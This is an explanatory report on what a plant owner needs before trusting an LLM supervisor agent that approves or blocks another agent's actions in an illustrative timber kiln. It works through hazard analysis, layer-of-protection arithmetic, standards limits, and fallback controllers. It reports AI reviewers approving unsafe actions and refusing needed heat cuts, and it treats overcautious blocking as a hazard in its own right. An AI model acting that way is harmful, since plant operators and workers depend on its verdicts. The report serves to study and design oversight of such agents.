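# What assurance an LLM supervisor agent needs before industrial use

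## What a supervisor agent does and what a prototype leaves unproven

A supervisor agent is a large language model (LLM), the kind of AI system behind chatbots, that reviews the actions another AI agent, the worker agent, proposes and approves, blocks or escalates each one. Developers pair the two because an agent that can plan a useful action can also plan a harmful one, and checking a proposal before it is carried out takes little effort. A worker agent in an office may propose sending an email, while one in an industrial plant may propose changing a temperature or starting a pump, where a wrong approval can spoil a batch, damage equipment or injure someone. A small team can build a supervisor agent that works in a demonstration in a weekend, but the company that runs the plant, the plant owner, needs to know much more than a demonstration can show before it hands over decisions.

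### The loop in a timber kiln

A timber-drying kiln is a closed, heated chamber for freshly sawn boards. Fans push hot air through the stack and vents let the damp air out. Boards that dry too fast crack, and boards that dry too slowly hold up the next load. Suppose a plant owner puts two agents in charge of the heat and vent settings of one such kiln. (The kiln is an invention, and any number attached to it is illustrative.) Ordinary controllers still hold the air at whatever the settings call for; the agents only change the settings. One round goes like this:

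1. Sensors report the air temperature, the humidity and the moisture left in the wood. The worker agent receives these readings together with a goal, such as a target moisture by a certain day without cracked boards.
2. The worker agent proposes an action, say more heat with the vents partly closed, and gives a reason.
3. The supervisor agent receives the proposal and its context: the readings, the recent trend, the kiln's operating rules and the worker agent's reason.
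4. It returns a verdict.
5. Ordinary software carries out an approved change, sends a blocked one back to the worker agent, or puts an escalated one in front of the control-room operator, the person on shift who watches the process and can intervene.

A separate over-temperature trip cuts the heat when the temperature passes a fixed limit, whatever either agent has decided.

*A Tutorial on Autonomous Fault-Tolerant Control Using Knowledge-Grounded LLM Agents* (Vyas, Gill and colleagues, 2026) defines the checking step as a function, z = V(x, a, K, M). The verdict z depends on the plant's state x, the proposed action a, a store K of knowledge about the plant, and a model M of how the plant behaves. The system carries out the action only if the verdict is "accept". After a rejection, the software adds the reason to the worker's next prompt and the worker tries again. If none of a fixed number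 of attempts is accepted, an engineered fallback takes over.

In their design, V is a set of rules or a simulation, and a language model only proposes moves. An earlier version of the loop, in *Autonomous Control Leveraging LLMs* (2025), has the same division. Each proposed move runs first in a digital twin, a simulated copy of the plant, and rule-based checks judge the result. *From Detection to Action* (2026) likewise rules out replacing safety validation with the language model. A supervisor agent puts a language model in the place of V. It can read free text and weigh circumstances that nobody wrote a rule for, but it lacks the main advantage of a deterministic check (a fixed rule in ordinary software or hardware), which is that it gives the same answer for the same input.

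### Hazards, trips and safe states

Most of the vocabulary that plant safety engineers use also applies to the kiln. A hazard is a source of possible harm, here an overheated load that can char or catch fire. A control function keeps the process where the plant owner wants it, as when a controller holds the air at its set temperature. A safety function prevents a hazard from starting, or detects its onset and brings the equipment to a safe state. The kiln's safe state is to have the heat off, so that the load stops getting hotter, though it may already be lost. The trip is the device that performs the safety function. Instrumentation Tools' *Trips and Interlocks* advises that a trip should not reset itself without a good justification, so someone has to find out why the kiln overheated before the heat comes back on.

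The kiln is a semi-critical setting, meaning a plant where failure mostly leads to lost product, damaged equipment or downtime, and where injury is possible but separate protection guards against it. Without the trip that provides this protection, the kiln would not qualify. This is a working definition, not a term from the standards.

The UK Health and Safety Executive's *Control systems* treats a system as safety related if it significantly reduces the risk of a hazard, or if the equipment needs it to reach or keep a safe state. The classification therefore depends on what the plant relies on the system to do, whatever the supplier calls it. If the trip is adequate without the agents, the supervisor agent can stay part of ordinary control. But the supervisor agent has taken on a safety function if the plant owner counts on it to stop the worker agent from overheating the kiln, perhaps without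 anyone having decided that it should. Instrumentation Tools' *Process control systems* calls for designers to show that the control system does not perform safety functions, which is harder when the system includes a reviewer whose job is to catch dangerous proposals.

### What a hackathon shows

Designs like this are quick to prototype. Holistic AI, the AI-governance company that co-hosted the Great Agent Hack 2025, reports that more than 200 builders produced 51 submissions at the weekend event in London that November. It says teams across the event had agents plan, review and verify tasks together.

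The judges asked about production use. *Multi-Agent Arena*, a participant's article in Towards Data Science, lists the criteria for the track on robust agents as speed and cost, the handling of tool failures and bad inputs, clean separation between agents, sensible fallbacks, and monitoring. Those are the right topics, but each team submitted a code repository, a short recorded demo and a poster or slide deck, and had about five minutes to pitch its project. None of these is a measured failure rate. Holistic AI's event page lists awards for the best pitch and the "most production-ready" project, among others, and the same team won both, perhaps deservedly. The organisers describe the projects as experimental.

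A second example, *Governed Incident Response*, is closer to plant use. It is an agent for workplace safety incidents, and its builder entered it in a hackathon in May 2026. Entrants had six hours, and the advice in AI Tinkerers' *Generative UI Global Hackathon Handbook* was "Shipping beats polish". The agent looks up emergency procedures, sends urgent notifications and drafts changes to procedures. Before any action runs, a layer of checks covers the user's role, the strength of the evidence and signs of invented content. The system then serves the request, refuses it, blocks it or sends it to a supervisor for approval.

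The demo has three queries. In the first, an operator asks how to test the air before entering a confined space and gets the procedure with its source. In the third, the system refuses a question about greenhouse-gas reporting because its evidence score is 0.41, below the threshold of 0.70. In the second, an operator reports a collapse in a confined space at a petroleum facility, and the agent tries to send a top-severity notification. The operator's role doesn't authorize this, so the software blocks the notification and puts it in the approval queue. This counts as the checks working in the demo, but whether it would be a good result on a real site depends on how soon somebody looked at the queue.

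The demo also has a replay mode, which runs through hardcoded events offline in case the venue's wireless network fails. This is a sensible precaution for a live demo, but it means an audience can watch the checks pass with no model running.

### What stays unknown

A plant owner cannot learn from three queries, or even thirty, how often the supervisor agent is wrong. Two error rates matter: the miss rate, which is the share of unsafe proposals that the agent approves, and the false-alarm rate, which is the share of safe proposals that it blocks or escalates. The closest published test of the loop gives little support for assuming that a reviewer with unknown error rates at least does no harm.

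In *OperAItor*, Vyas and Mercangöz (2026) simulated a chemical reactor feeding a distillation column and ran it through twenty fault scenarios, such as a failed pump or a loss of cooling. A language model proposed up to three commands at a time. In one of the five set-ups they compared, a second call to the same model reviewed whether each proposal addressed the fault, acted in the right direction, was proportionate and stayed clear of the protective limits. If the reviewer accepted none of four attempts, the system sent no new command. Ordinary control and eleven independent interlocks kept operating either way.

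With no agents, 18 of the 20 scenarios ended in a plant stop. The small model GPT-5 nano, free to intervene every few minutes, cut the stops to 9 without review and 11 with it. When the same model acted only on new events, there were 7 stops without review and 6 with it. Review made no difference for two open models, Qwen3 8B and Mistral 7B. For the weakest model, Llama 3.2 3B, review raised the count from 13 to 15, while a set-up with fixed admissibility rules cut it to 7. In the GPT-5 nano runs where review hurt, the reviewer approved some proposals that led to later trips and rejected others that might have kept the plant running.

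Each combination ran only once, so a difference of one or two stops could be luck, and these models are far weaker than the best of late 2026. The result therefore doesn't show whether supervisor agents work in general, but it does cast doubt on the assumption that a second opinion can only help. Even this campaign of 500 simulated runs, designed to compare validators, did not measure miss and false-alarm rates separately.

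A prototype also leaves rare events untested. A demo of the kiln would show ordinary proposals on an ordinary day, but the dangerous ones will mostly come from combinations nobody staged, such as a vent that has jammed shut behind an unusually wet load. A harmful proposal can also look harmless. In one of Vyas and Mercangöz's scenarios, a drum was leaking and the unreviewed agent lowered the drum's target level. The command was legal and within range, but it drained the drum faster, and the plant tripped after about 23 minutes. With no agent, it would have lasted about 46. Blocking every doubtful proposal can also be dangerous, because blocking a proposal to cut the heat leaves the kiln hot. In four of the scenarios, no single permitted action would have kept the plant within its limits, and the right response was to escalate. Tests that contain only recoverable faults don't show whether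 a supervisor agent can recognise such a case.

The kiln's supervisor agent receives largely the same inputs as the worker agent, so if a moisture sensor drifts, both can reason soundly from a wrong reading. In a simulated timber kiln at the Swedish research institute RISE, none of the AI models tested noticed a drifting moisture sensor, according to ETN's *Ingen AI-agent upptäckte den felaktiga sensorn*.

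A demo also runs while the model is available and delays do no harm. In *OperAItor*, review lengthened the average GPT-5 nano decision from 8 seconds to 20, and the Qwen decision from 66 to 96, but the simulation paused during each decision, so the delay had no effect. A kiln is slow enough that such delays hardly matter, but an outage is more serious. A plant that rents its model over the internet depends on another company's service agreement, as Vyas and colleagues point out. Somebody has to decide beforehand what the heat and vents should do if no verdict arrives all night.

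Finally, the model used in a demonstration may not be the one in use a year later, because providers can change a hosted model without notice. Vyas and colleagues recommend fixing the model version and logging it with every decision. At each update, they recommend replaying a set of recorded fault scenarios and deciding whether to accept the update based on its verdicts, not its wording. The builder of the incident agent froze the version of one software library for the day of the hackathon. A plant owner needs to control the version of the model itself for as long as the kiln runs.

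### Advice and action

How much these gaps matter depends on what happens after the verdict. Suppose the kiln's supervisor agent approves a bad change, more heat with the vents closed. If approval only puts a recommendation on a screen, the control-room operator can look at the load, disagree and leave the settings alone, and the mistake takes up only a minute of attention. If software carries out the approval, the heat goes up straight away, and the next safeguard is the trip. A miss rate that is tolerable when the agent advises can therefore be far too high when the same agent acts. If the agents stop working, a kiln that used them only for advice runs as it did before they were installed, but one that depends on them for its next setting is stuck at the last one.

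Vyas and colleagues make it a principle that the language model never has the authority to act. A supervisor agent whose approval goes directly to the controllers breaks that principle, even though the worker agent beneath it still only proposes actions. Requiring an operator's approval may not be enough either, because an operator who has accepted a hundred good recommendations may accept the next one without checking it, and the model is then in effect making the decision.

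### Where industry stood in late 2026

Most of what suppliers sell still gives advice and leaves the action to people. In April 2026 Honeywell released a control-room assistant that uses language models to warn operators of trouble. Automation World's *Honeywell Releases AI Industrial Operations Technology* (2026) reports that in pilots at Chevron and TotalEnergies, its predictions came an average of 5 to 10 minutes before the alarm, and operators took the corrective action. Rockwell Automation, which makes industrial controllers, showed agents that propose changes to the controllers' programs; engineers test the changes in simulation and authorise them. iProUP reports that Rockwell expects to sell the coordinating platform from the first quarter of 2027. Rockwell's survey of 1,560 manufacturing leaders found AI in 34% of operations, but that figure covers AI of every kind and does not show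 who has the authority to act.

Companies' announced plans are moving towards agents that take action. On 21 October 2026, Schneider Electric, NVIDIA and Hewlett Packard Enterprise said they would develop agents to "recommend or initiate corrective actions", with staff keeping control of critical decisions, Chemical Processing reported. How much control staff keep depends on which decisions count as critical. Closing a kiln's vents is routine on most days and a serious mistake on a few, and whoever lists the critical decisions must do so without knowing which days those will be.

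AI agents already control part of at least one large plant. Aramco and the automation supplier Yokogawa have commissioned them on a gas-treatment unit at Fadhili in Saudi Arabia. Engineer Live's *Autonomous control has reached a new milestone at Aramco's Fadhili gas plant* reports that the unit uses 10 to 15% less steam and amine (the solvent that strips out acid gas) in early results. The agents use reinforcement learning, which trains a controller by trial and error, in this case on a detailed simulator of the plant. They are not language models reading one another's proposals, so their record is poor evidence for a supervisor agent. Yokogawa's way of introducing them is more instructive. It began in simulation, then moved to the plant one subsection at a time, and left the existing safety and interlock functions intact.

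TechTarget's *Industrial AI agents are not autonomous equipment* reports that production use of LLM-based agents remains limited, partly because companies cannot yet verify that the agents are reliable. Similarly, the head of the network business at Advania, an IT services company, told the Finnish outlet ETN that he knew of no industrial site in Finland where AI changes the operation of the plant's network without human approval. He wants an AI system to present a plan for undoing each change before it makes one. A network setting is easier to restore than a stack of cracked boards. He would start with tasks whose worst effects the site can contain, and loosen the limits as the system proves to work.

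## Setting the tolerable failure rate

The tolerable failure rate for a supervisor agent depends on how much harm a mistake can do and on what else would stop that harm. Safety engineers first list what can go wrong, then judge how bad each event would be, then decide how often they could accept it, and finally calculate how reliable the protections have to be. The kiln's numbers below are illustrative, but engineers use the same method for chemical plants and offshore platforms.

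### From a hazard to a target

The usual first step is a hazard and operability study (HAZOP), a workshop for people who design, run and maintain the plant. They take the plant one section at a time and combine a quantity, such as temperature or flow, with a guideword, such as "more", "less" or "reverse" (Lundteigen, *Functional Safety*, 2026). For each combination, they write down the possible causes, the consequences and the existing protections. In the kiln, "more temperature" might come from a stuck heating valve, a faulty sensor or a bad change that the supervisor agent approved. The consequence is a charred load or a fire, and the existing protection is the trip.

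A HAZOP suits faults in equipment better than faults in decisions. Systems-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), which Nancy Leveson developed at MIT, starts from the commands instead. For each command, the analysts ask when giving or withholding it would be dangerous, and whether it could come too early or too late, stop too soon or go on too long. A supervisor agent can fail in all of these ways. It can approve more heat with the vents closed. It can also block a cut in heat that the kiln needs, which a team looking only for bad approvals would miss. It can escalate a proposal that the control-room operator doesn't see until morning, or approve a hot spell that lasts two hours too long.

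Both methods are hard to apply to the inside of a language model. Adelard's *Characterisation of safety of AI technologies and AI framework* (2026), written for the UK's nuclear regulator, gives two reasons: AI applications generally lack a specification of what they should do, and their decision process is opaque. Adelard recommends analysing the whole system around the AI before the AI component itself. For the kiln, that means working out what happens if the heat rises with the vents closed before examining why a model might approve it.

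The team then rates each event for severity and frequency. On Lundteigen's five-point scales, a kiln fire that injures somebody scores 3 for severity, and one that could kill somebody scores 4. An event that happens at least once a year scores 5 for frequency. A risk matrix, a grid of severity against frequency, shows which combinations the company must always reduce, which it can leave alone, and which lie in between. For those in between, British practice is to add protection until the cost of adding more would be grossly disproportionate to the benefit.

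The threshold can also be a plain frequency. Lundteigen gives the example of the offshore industry, which often tolerates losing a main safety function, such as the escape routes, no more than once in 10,000 years. The limit for a single event that could cause such a loss is typically ten times stricter. Suppose the plant owner will accept one kiln fire in 1,000 years from the agents' proposals. This limit is looser than an oil platform's, which is reasonable for a building that few people enter, but the owner is still deciding to accept some harm and should do so openly.

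A load that chars without catching fire is only a loss of product, and the owner can set a separate, looser target for it. IEC 61508, the general standard for functional safety, mainly covers harm to people and the environment. But its draft third edition, BSI's *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems*, also allows companies to use it for systems that protect equipment or product.

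### Multiplying the layers

Layer of protection analysis (LOPA) links the target to the protections. The analyst takes one sequence of events, starts from how often the initiating event happens, and multiplies by each layer's probability of failure on demand (PFD), the chance that the layer does not work when the plant needs it:

accidents per year = initiating events per year × PFD₁ × PFD₂ × …

*Key Issues after 30 Years of Implementing LOPA* (Bridges, Dowell and Massello, 2026), co-written by two of the method's originators, sets out when this multiplication is valid. Each layer must be independent of the initiating event and the other layers, since a shared fault can make the true accident rate far higher than the product. The PFD must be right for that device in that plant, and the owner must maintain and test the device well enough to keep it right. Bridges and his co-authors report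 that users often pick values from a list without checking that they fit the device and plant, and without doing the maintenance and testing needed to keep them accurate.

One hazard usually has several causes, and the analyst adds up the accident frequencies from each. In Lundteigen's example, the causes of overpressure in a separator tank together give one accident in 833 years, while the target is at most one in 10,000 years. Adding a safety function with a PFD of 0.05 reduces the total to one in 16,667 years, which meets the target.

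The standards sort safety functions into four safety integrity levels (SILs). The risk reduction in the third column is 1 divided by the PFD, as in the 61508 Association's *SIL Calculations and use of IEC 61508-6* (2024).

| SIL | Low demand: PFD | Low demand: risk reduction | High or continuous demand: dangerous failures per hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 to 0.1 | 10 to 100 times | 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ |
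| 2 | 0.001 to 0.01 | 100 to 1,000 times | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ |
| 3 | 0.0001 to 0.001 | 1,000 to 10,000 times | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ |
| 4 | 0.00001 to 0.0001 | 10,000 to 100,000 times | 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁸ |

The PFD figures apply when the plant places a demand on the safety function no more than once a year. Intertek's *How End-Product Applications and Standard Requirements Determine Functional Safety* (2026) classes a function with more frequent demands as high-demand mode, and one that keeps the equipment safe as part of normal operation as continuous mode. The hourly figures apply in both. The measures differ because a rarely used protection can break and stay broken until the next test finds the fault, so the risk depends on the chance that it is broken when a demand comes. If demands come often, the next one will probably arrive before the next test, and the accident rate then depends on how often the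 protection breaks.

### The kiln's numbers

The worker agent makes 100 proposals a day, or 36,500 a year. Suppose 1 in 10,000 is unsafe, meaning it would set the load on fire unless something stopped it. The supervisor agent misses 10% of unsafe proposals, and the trip has a probability of failure on demand (PFD) of 0.01.

- Unsafe proposals: 36,500 × 0.0001 = 3.65 a year
- Unsafe proposals that the supervisor agent approves: 3.65 × 0.10 = 0.365 a year
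- Accidents, when the trip fails as well: 0.365 × 0.01 = 0.00365 a year

That is one accident in about 274 years. The target is one in 1,000, so the accident rate is 3.65 times too high.

Bridges and colleagues advise against closing the gap with factors such as the chance that an overheated load catches fire, or that someone is near the kiln when it does. They say analysts often use such factors to "cook" a result that has come out too high. Their guidance sets the chance that a person is present at 1 if the response to an alarm is to go to the area, and an operator would go to look at a kiln that is too hot.

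The supervisor agent also reduces accidents by less than its tenfold reduction in demands suggests. Without it, the trip would receive 3.65 demands a year and would be in high-demand mode. For that mode, Bridges and colleagues ignore the demand rate and use the trip's own failure rate, which is twice the PFD divided by the time between tests. With one test a year, this is 0.02 failures a year, or one accident in 50 years. The supervisor agent therefore reduces the kiln's accident rate from one in 50 years to one in 274 years, a factor of about 5.5.

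### Three ways to close the gap

Any one of these changes would meet the target on paper:

| Change | From | To | Accidents per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lower miss rate | 10% | 2.7% | 3.65 × 0.027 × 0.01 = 0.00099 |
| Better trip | PFD 0.01 | PFD 0.0027 | 3.65 × 0.10 × 0.0027 = 0.00099 |
| Fixed limits ahead of the supervisor agent | none | stop 73% of unsafe proposals | 3.65 × 0.27 × 0.10 × 0.01 = 0.00099 |

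A PFD of 0.0027 is in the SIL 2 range, but a SIL 2 rating is not enough by itself, because a trip with a PFD of 0.005 is also SIL 2 and would leave the kiln with one accident in about 550 years. More frequent testing would lower the PFD, which is proportional to the time between tests. Testing the present trip every 100 days instead of every year would be enough. But Lundteigen points out that more testing compensates for unreliable equipment without making it more reliable. SIL 2 also brings stricter requirements for hardware, software and working procedures. The calculated PFD can also omit the most common ways for a trip to fail. Bridges and colleagues argue that standard calculations count only the instruments and omit human errors, such as leaving the trip bypassed after maintenance. They say these errors can reduce a trip calculated as SIL 3 to SIL 1 in practice.

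A better trip helps against every cause of overheating, including those unrelated to the agents. IEC 61511, the functional-safety standard for the process industry, sets the lowest failure rate that an owner may assume for ordinary controls. In the first edition, which India adopted unchanged as the Bureau of Indian Standards' *IS/IEC 61511-1* (2003), this is 10⁻⁵ dangerous failures per hour, or about one in 11 years. At that rate, with the present trip, the kiln's ordinary heat controller could cause 0.00088 accidents a year, nearly as many as the whole target for the agents. The better trip would cut this to 0.00024.

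Fixed limits are deterministic checks, such as a rule that the heat may never go up while the vents are closed. The calculation assumes that the supervisor agent still catches 90% of the mistakes that get past them. That rate may be too high, because simple rules stop the obvious mistakes and leave the subtle ones, which the supervisor agent is also more likely to miss.

### The tenfold limit

The owner could not claim credit for a lower miss rate, although lowering it looks like the easiest change because a better model or prompt might be enough. Clause 9.3.2 of the 2016 edition of IEC 61511 limits the credit for the basic process control system, the ordinary equipment that keeps the process running. The risk reduction claimed for such a layer "shall be less than or equal to 10", according to Ed Marszal, president of the safety consultancy Kenexis, who reads the clause out in a podcast.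 Clause 9.4.2 of the first edition sets the limit at "below 10" for a control system that does not conform to the safety standards. An owner who claims more than that has to design the system to the standard's requirements.

The clause limits only some of the layers that fall outside the standard. A mechanical relief valve, for example, contains no electronics and can have a PFD of 0.01. But the limit would probably apply to a supervisor agent, because the agent reads signals from the process and helps decide what the equipment does next, which fits Lundteigen's definition of a control system. If the owner insists that the agent is protection and not control, then it is a safety function that runs on programmable electronics, and a claim that it reduces risk more than tenfold would put it at SIL 1 or above. It would then have to meet the standard, and whether a language model can do that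 is a question about certification.

A miss rate of 2.7% is a 37-fold risk reduction. An ordinary supervisor agent may achieve that and make the kiln safer, but the LOPA worksheet would still show a miss rate of 0.1 and one accident in 274 years. Lundteigen explains the limit by saying that nobody can argue that ordinary control is more reliable than the least reliable safety function the standard recognises.

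The owner could try to avoid this by treating the two agents as a single control system that makes 0.1 dangerous demands on the trip each year, and claiming no separate credit for the supervisor agent. That rate is 1.1 × 10⁻⁵ per hour, just above the floor, so the first edition would not forbid it. But the owner would then have to show that the pair endangers the kiln only once in ten years. Bridges and colleagues want a written statistical defence for any rate better than published data, and a new pair of agents has hardly any published data.

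Tenfold is also the maximum credit for a layer, and the conditions Marszal lists for receiving it include independence, testing, documentation, protection against tampering and control of changes. If tests showed a miss rate of 30%, the credit should be only about threefold.

Clause 9.3.4 also affects the fixed limits. If a failure of the control system starts the sequence, the owner may claim only one further layer in that system. In Marszal's example, a fired heater's flow controller fails, and the owner can claim either an alarm that an operator answers or an automatic cut to a minimum flame, but not both. In the kiln, the worker agent starts the sequence, and it is part of the control system. So if the fixed limits run in the same control system as the supervisor agent, the owner can claim either the limits or the supervisor agent, but not both, and again cannot meet the target. To claim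 both, the owner needs to put the limits on separate equipment.

### How far to trust the result

The kiln misses its target by a factor of 3.65, which is smaller than the error in the method. Bridges and colleagues put the uncertainty in a typical LOPA input at a factor of ten either way. The owner cannot expect these errors to cancel, because the same managers and maintenance staff look after every layer, so a site that neglects one layer probably neglects the others.

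Their cautionary example is nuclear power, where licensing studies put the chance of a core meltdown at one in a million per reactor per year. By their count, five to eight reactors have melted down in about 9,000 reactor-years, roughly 550 to 900 times the predicted rate. They consider any calculated risk below one in 10,000 years meaningless, and the kiln's target is only slightly above that threshold. They advise trusting comparisons between options more than the numbers themselves. The kiln's 274-year figure could easily be 30 years, but a better trip is justified either way.

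The least certain input is the share of unsafe proposals. Schall (2026), in *Safe integration of Large Language Models into industrial process control*, ran language models 50 times on simulated plant scenarios, and they proposed unsafe actions in 10% to 70% of runs, depending on the scenario. These figures don't carry over directly to a year of ordinary drying, but they are far above 1 in 10,000. If the kiln's true share were 1 in 1,000, 3.65 unsafe changes a year would get past the supervisor agent. The trip would be in high-demand mode, and the accident rate would return to about one every 50 years.

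A smaller error would also matter. The kiln needs its total risk reduced by a factor of 3,650 to get from 3.65 unsafe proposals a year to the target. According to Kenexis' *When all you eggs are BPCS and SIS protection layers*, the 2016 edition requires extra work when instruments and controls alone must reduce risk by a factor of 10,000 or more. The owner has to reconsider a safer process or protection without instruments, look again at faults the layers could share, and as a last resort calculate the effect of those faults. A rate of three unsafe proposals in 10,000 would put the kiln above that threshold.

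The owner can check the assumption once the agents are running. *Functional safety* (2008), the Bureau of Indian Standards' publication of the guidance to the first edition, advises periodically reviewing how often the plant actually calls on each safety function, and says a higher rate than assumed may require a different SIL. For the kiln, bad approvals should set off the trip about once in three years. If that estimate is right, two such trips in the first year would happen by chance only about one time in twenty, so the owner should first suspect the estimate. This check works only if somebody records and investigates each trip. Bridges and colleagues say that a plant should report 20 to 100 near misses for every loss, but that industry reports about two.

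### When blocking is the hazard

Refusing a needed heat cut leaves the trip to protect an overheating kiln, so blocked proposals can't all be counted as safe, as they have been so far. One such refusal a year would add one demand on the trip, nearly three times as many as all the bad approvals together. With a 0.01 chance that the trip fails on demand, refusals alone would cause 1 × 0.01 accidents a year, or one in 100 years, which is ten times the target.

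Making the supervisor agent stricter can lower the miss rate, but it may also make the agent refuse needed heat cuts. Reducing the miss rate from 10% to 2.7% prevents about 0.27 demands on the trip a year. One extra refusal of a needed heat cut every four years would roughly cancel that gain, and a test that contained only dangerous proposals would not detect such refusals.

Most wrongful blocks do less harm, but they can be frequent. If the supervisor agent blocked or escalated 1% of safe proposals, the operator would see one false alarm a day. Boards would dry late, and the operator would have good reason to start approving everything.

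An unnecessary stop can also be dangerous. Bridges and colleagues warn that plants with too many safety functions shut down needlessly, and that accidents can happen during the restart. Kenexis describes the same problem with fired heaters. After a full shutdown, operators must purge the firebox and relight the burners, which can upset the equipment downstream. If the heater tubes can withstand it, some companies delay the trip and have the ordinary controls turn the flame down to a minimum first. A kiln might have a similar middle setting, with low heat and the fans running, which would keep the load from overheating without letting it sit warm and damp.

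The first edition of IEC 61511 requires the owner to specify a maximum rate of unnecessary shutdowns for a trip (an automatic safety shutdown). The owner must also identify states that are safe individually but dangerous when they occur together. For example, turning the heat off is safe for one kiln. But if six kilns draw steam from one boiler and their supervisor agents, all running the same model, turn the heat off in the same minute, the boiler's steam suddenly has nowhere to go.

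## Limiting the supervisor with protections that do not rely on it

The plant owner can probably claim no more than a tenfold risk reduction for the supervisor agent, so most of the kiln's protection has to come from equipment that behaves the same way whatever the agent decides. Usually, the model gives advice or chooses settings within fixed bounds, deterministic checks enforce those bounds, and a separate trip acts if the process still passes a limit.

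Du, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *Strategies for Deploying AI Agents in Production at Scientific User Facilities*, recommend this division for the Advanced Photon Source, an X-ray research facility at Argonne National Laboratory in Illinois. They would treat an agent that controls instruments as "a fallible operator rather than as a safety controller". An instruction in a prompt does not count as a limit, because the model may misread it or apply it wrongly. If the kiln's prompt says that the air must stay below 75 °C, the supervisor agent may still approve 85 °C. If the heat controller rejects any setting above 75 °C, that approval has no effect. (These temperatures, like all the kiln's numbers, are illustrative.)

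The limit should also be as close as possible to the equipment. Du and colleagues prefer to put it in firmware or the control system. Where neither will do, they put it in the software tools that the agent calls. A limit inside the agent's software doesn't stop a script or a second agent that sends commands by another route. Du and colleagues suggest a gateway between the agents' computer and the control system, which lets the agents read a named set of channels and write only to the few that the task needs. Changing the agent's code or prompt cannot widen that access. The kiln's gateway would accept heat and vent settings, at most a few changes an hour, and would have no channel for the trip's limit. Siemens' *Industrial Artificial Intelligence Orchestration Layer* is a similar commercial product. According to the company, it passes an AI model's suggestion to a controller only if the suggestion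 is consistent with the machine's current state, its interlocks and the plant's rules.

Counting safety layers is a poor way to judge a design. *Process Safety Trust Layer*, a hackathon entry in which Google's Gemini model runs a simulated chemical plant, claims three independent safety layers: a policy script, a proxy that inspects prompts, and a second Gemini that monitors the sensor readings. The script can enforce a limit, but the second Gemini is another supervisor agent and may make the same mistakes as the first.

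### A simple controller in reserve

Rejecting bad settings doesn't help if the kiln is already too hot. The trip would cut the heat, but the owner would like something gentler to happen first. The Simplex pattern, which the computer scientist Lui Sha and his colleagues developed in the 1990s so that engineers could try new control software on running equipment, provides it with three parts:

- a complex controller, which performs well but which nobody can fully verify
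- a simple controller, which performs less well but which engineers can verify
- a switching rule, which watches the measured state and hands control to the simple controller while it can still recover

In the kiln, the two agents together are the complex controller. The simple one is a fixed program that sets low heat and keeps the fans running. The switching rule needs a temperature, and the owner can derive it:

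switching temperature + fastest rise × (time between checks + time for the backup to take effect) < trip temperature

Suppose the trip acts at 90 °C, the air can warm by at most 1 °C a minute, and the rule checks the temperature once a minute. The heating coils keep warming the air for 5 minutes after the backup turns them down. The air can rise by up to 6 °C after it reaches the threshold, so the threshold must be below 84 °C. The owner picks 80 °C to leave some margin.

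This rule uses none of the agents' reasoning, so it also works against mistakes nobody thought of. But it does rely on the thermometer and the figure of 1 °C a minute. If a nearly dry load warms twice as fast as the wet loads the engineers measured, no margin is left.

In the earlier figures, 0.365 bad approvals and one refused heat cut reached the trip each year, and the trip failed once in 100 demands. Suppose the backup fails one time in ten and runs on equipment separate from both the agents' control system and the trip, so that the owner can claim credit for it. Bad approvals then cause 0.365 × 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.000365 accidents a year, and refusals cause 1 × 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.001. The total is about one accident in 730 years, which still misses the target of one in 1,000 years.

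Most of the remaining risk comes from the supervisor agent refusing heat cuts that are needed. The owner can remove this risk by letting the worker agent cut the heat without the supervisor agent's approval, which leaves one accident in about 2,700 years. An unnecessary heat cut delays drying somewhat, which is minor compared with an accident, but a site with six kilns on one boiler would still have to limit how fast they all cut back together.

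### When no verdict arrives

The same backup can take over when the supervisor agent is slow or unavailable. In *Autonomous Control Leveraging LLMs*, language models controlled a bench-top rig with two small heaters. Decisions took 34 seconds on average and 73 at worst on the real rig, compared with 12 and 93 in a simulated copy. The real rig was slower on average partly because the heaters kept warming while the model worked, so the readings in the next prompt conflicted with what the model expected and it needed more attempts.

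A kiln that warms by 1 °C a minute could gain about 1.6 °C in 93 seconds, which does no harm. The owner should still set the deadline for a verdict from the worst delay, since the average doesn't show it. A late approval is a separate problem, because extra heat that was right at two o'clock may be wrong by three. Du and colleagues want each approval to apply to one specific change under stated conditions, which the software checks again just before it acts. An approval at the kiln might lapse after five minutes, or as soon as the air temperature has changed by 2 °C.

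In *From Detection to Action*, a separate safety system in the plant starts a fail-safe strategy if the agents find no valid plan within a set time. The design in *Autonomous Control Leveraging LLMs* also includes a fallback, but in the experiments the software used the last or best attempt when the attempts ran out, even if none had passed the checks. That is reasonable in a bench test of how well models recover from faults, but in a plant it could allow a proposal that failed the checks to be carried out. The owner should therefore test that the fallback starts when the attempts run out.

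Du and colleagues describe software that responds to an outage by retrying the first model and then switching to one on a local computer, but they want the user to know about the switch or a person to approve it. For a supervisor agent, approval seems the better choice, because the owner may never have measured the second model's miss rate. An outage can also leave it unclear whether the equipment carried out the last command. If the command was "raise the temperature by 5 °C", sending it again may raise the temperature by 10 °C in total. A command that gives the setting itself, such as "72 °C", does no harm if the software repeats it.

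Holding the last setting when the service fails is often unsafe. Suppose the agents approve three hours of high heat and plan to reduce it afterwards. If the service fails in the second hour, the heat stays high all night, within every limit, and the boards crack. It is better for each approved setting to expire, so that the kiln returns to the fixed drying schedule it followed before the agents were installed.

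Some processes can't simply stop. Du and colleagues say that an out-of-range request should "fail closed", meaning it never reaches the hardware. This suits a microscope stage, which stays where it is when no command arrives. But a chemical reactor that produces its own heat keeps heating up, and a cattle barn with its fans off can become dangerous to the animals. In these plants the safe state is an active one, such as feed off and cooling on full. It needs power, a working pump and a running controller, so the owner has to include failures of all three in the accident calculation. Engineers also choose what each valve does when it loses power, and while a kiln's heating valve should close, a reactor's cooling valve should usually open.

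Elsewhere a stop is safe but disruptive. At the Advanced Light Source, a particle accelerator at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory in California, any interruption of the beam means losing at least 30 minutes and sometimes several hours, according to *Agentic Artificial Intelligence for Multistage Physics Experiments* (Hellert, Bertwistle and colleagues, 2025). Dozens of experiments on more than 40 beamlines have to wait in the meantime. A supervisor agent that stops the machine whenever it is in doubt would be impractical there.

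### Checking written rules as the kiln runs

In runtime monitoring, ordinary software compares each state or proposed action with written rules while the system is working. One rule already suggested for the kiln is that the heat may never go up while the vents are closed. In plain logic:

ALWAYS: IF the vents are closed, THEN new heat setting ≤ present heat setting

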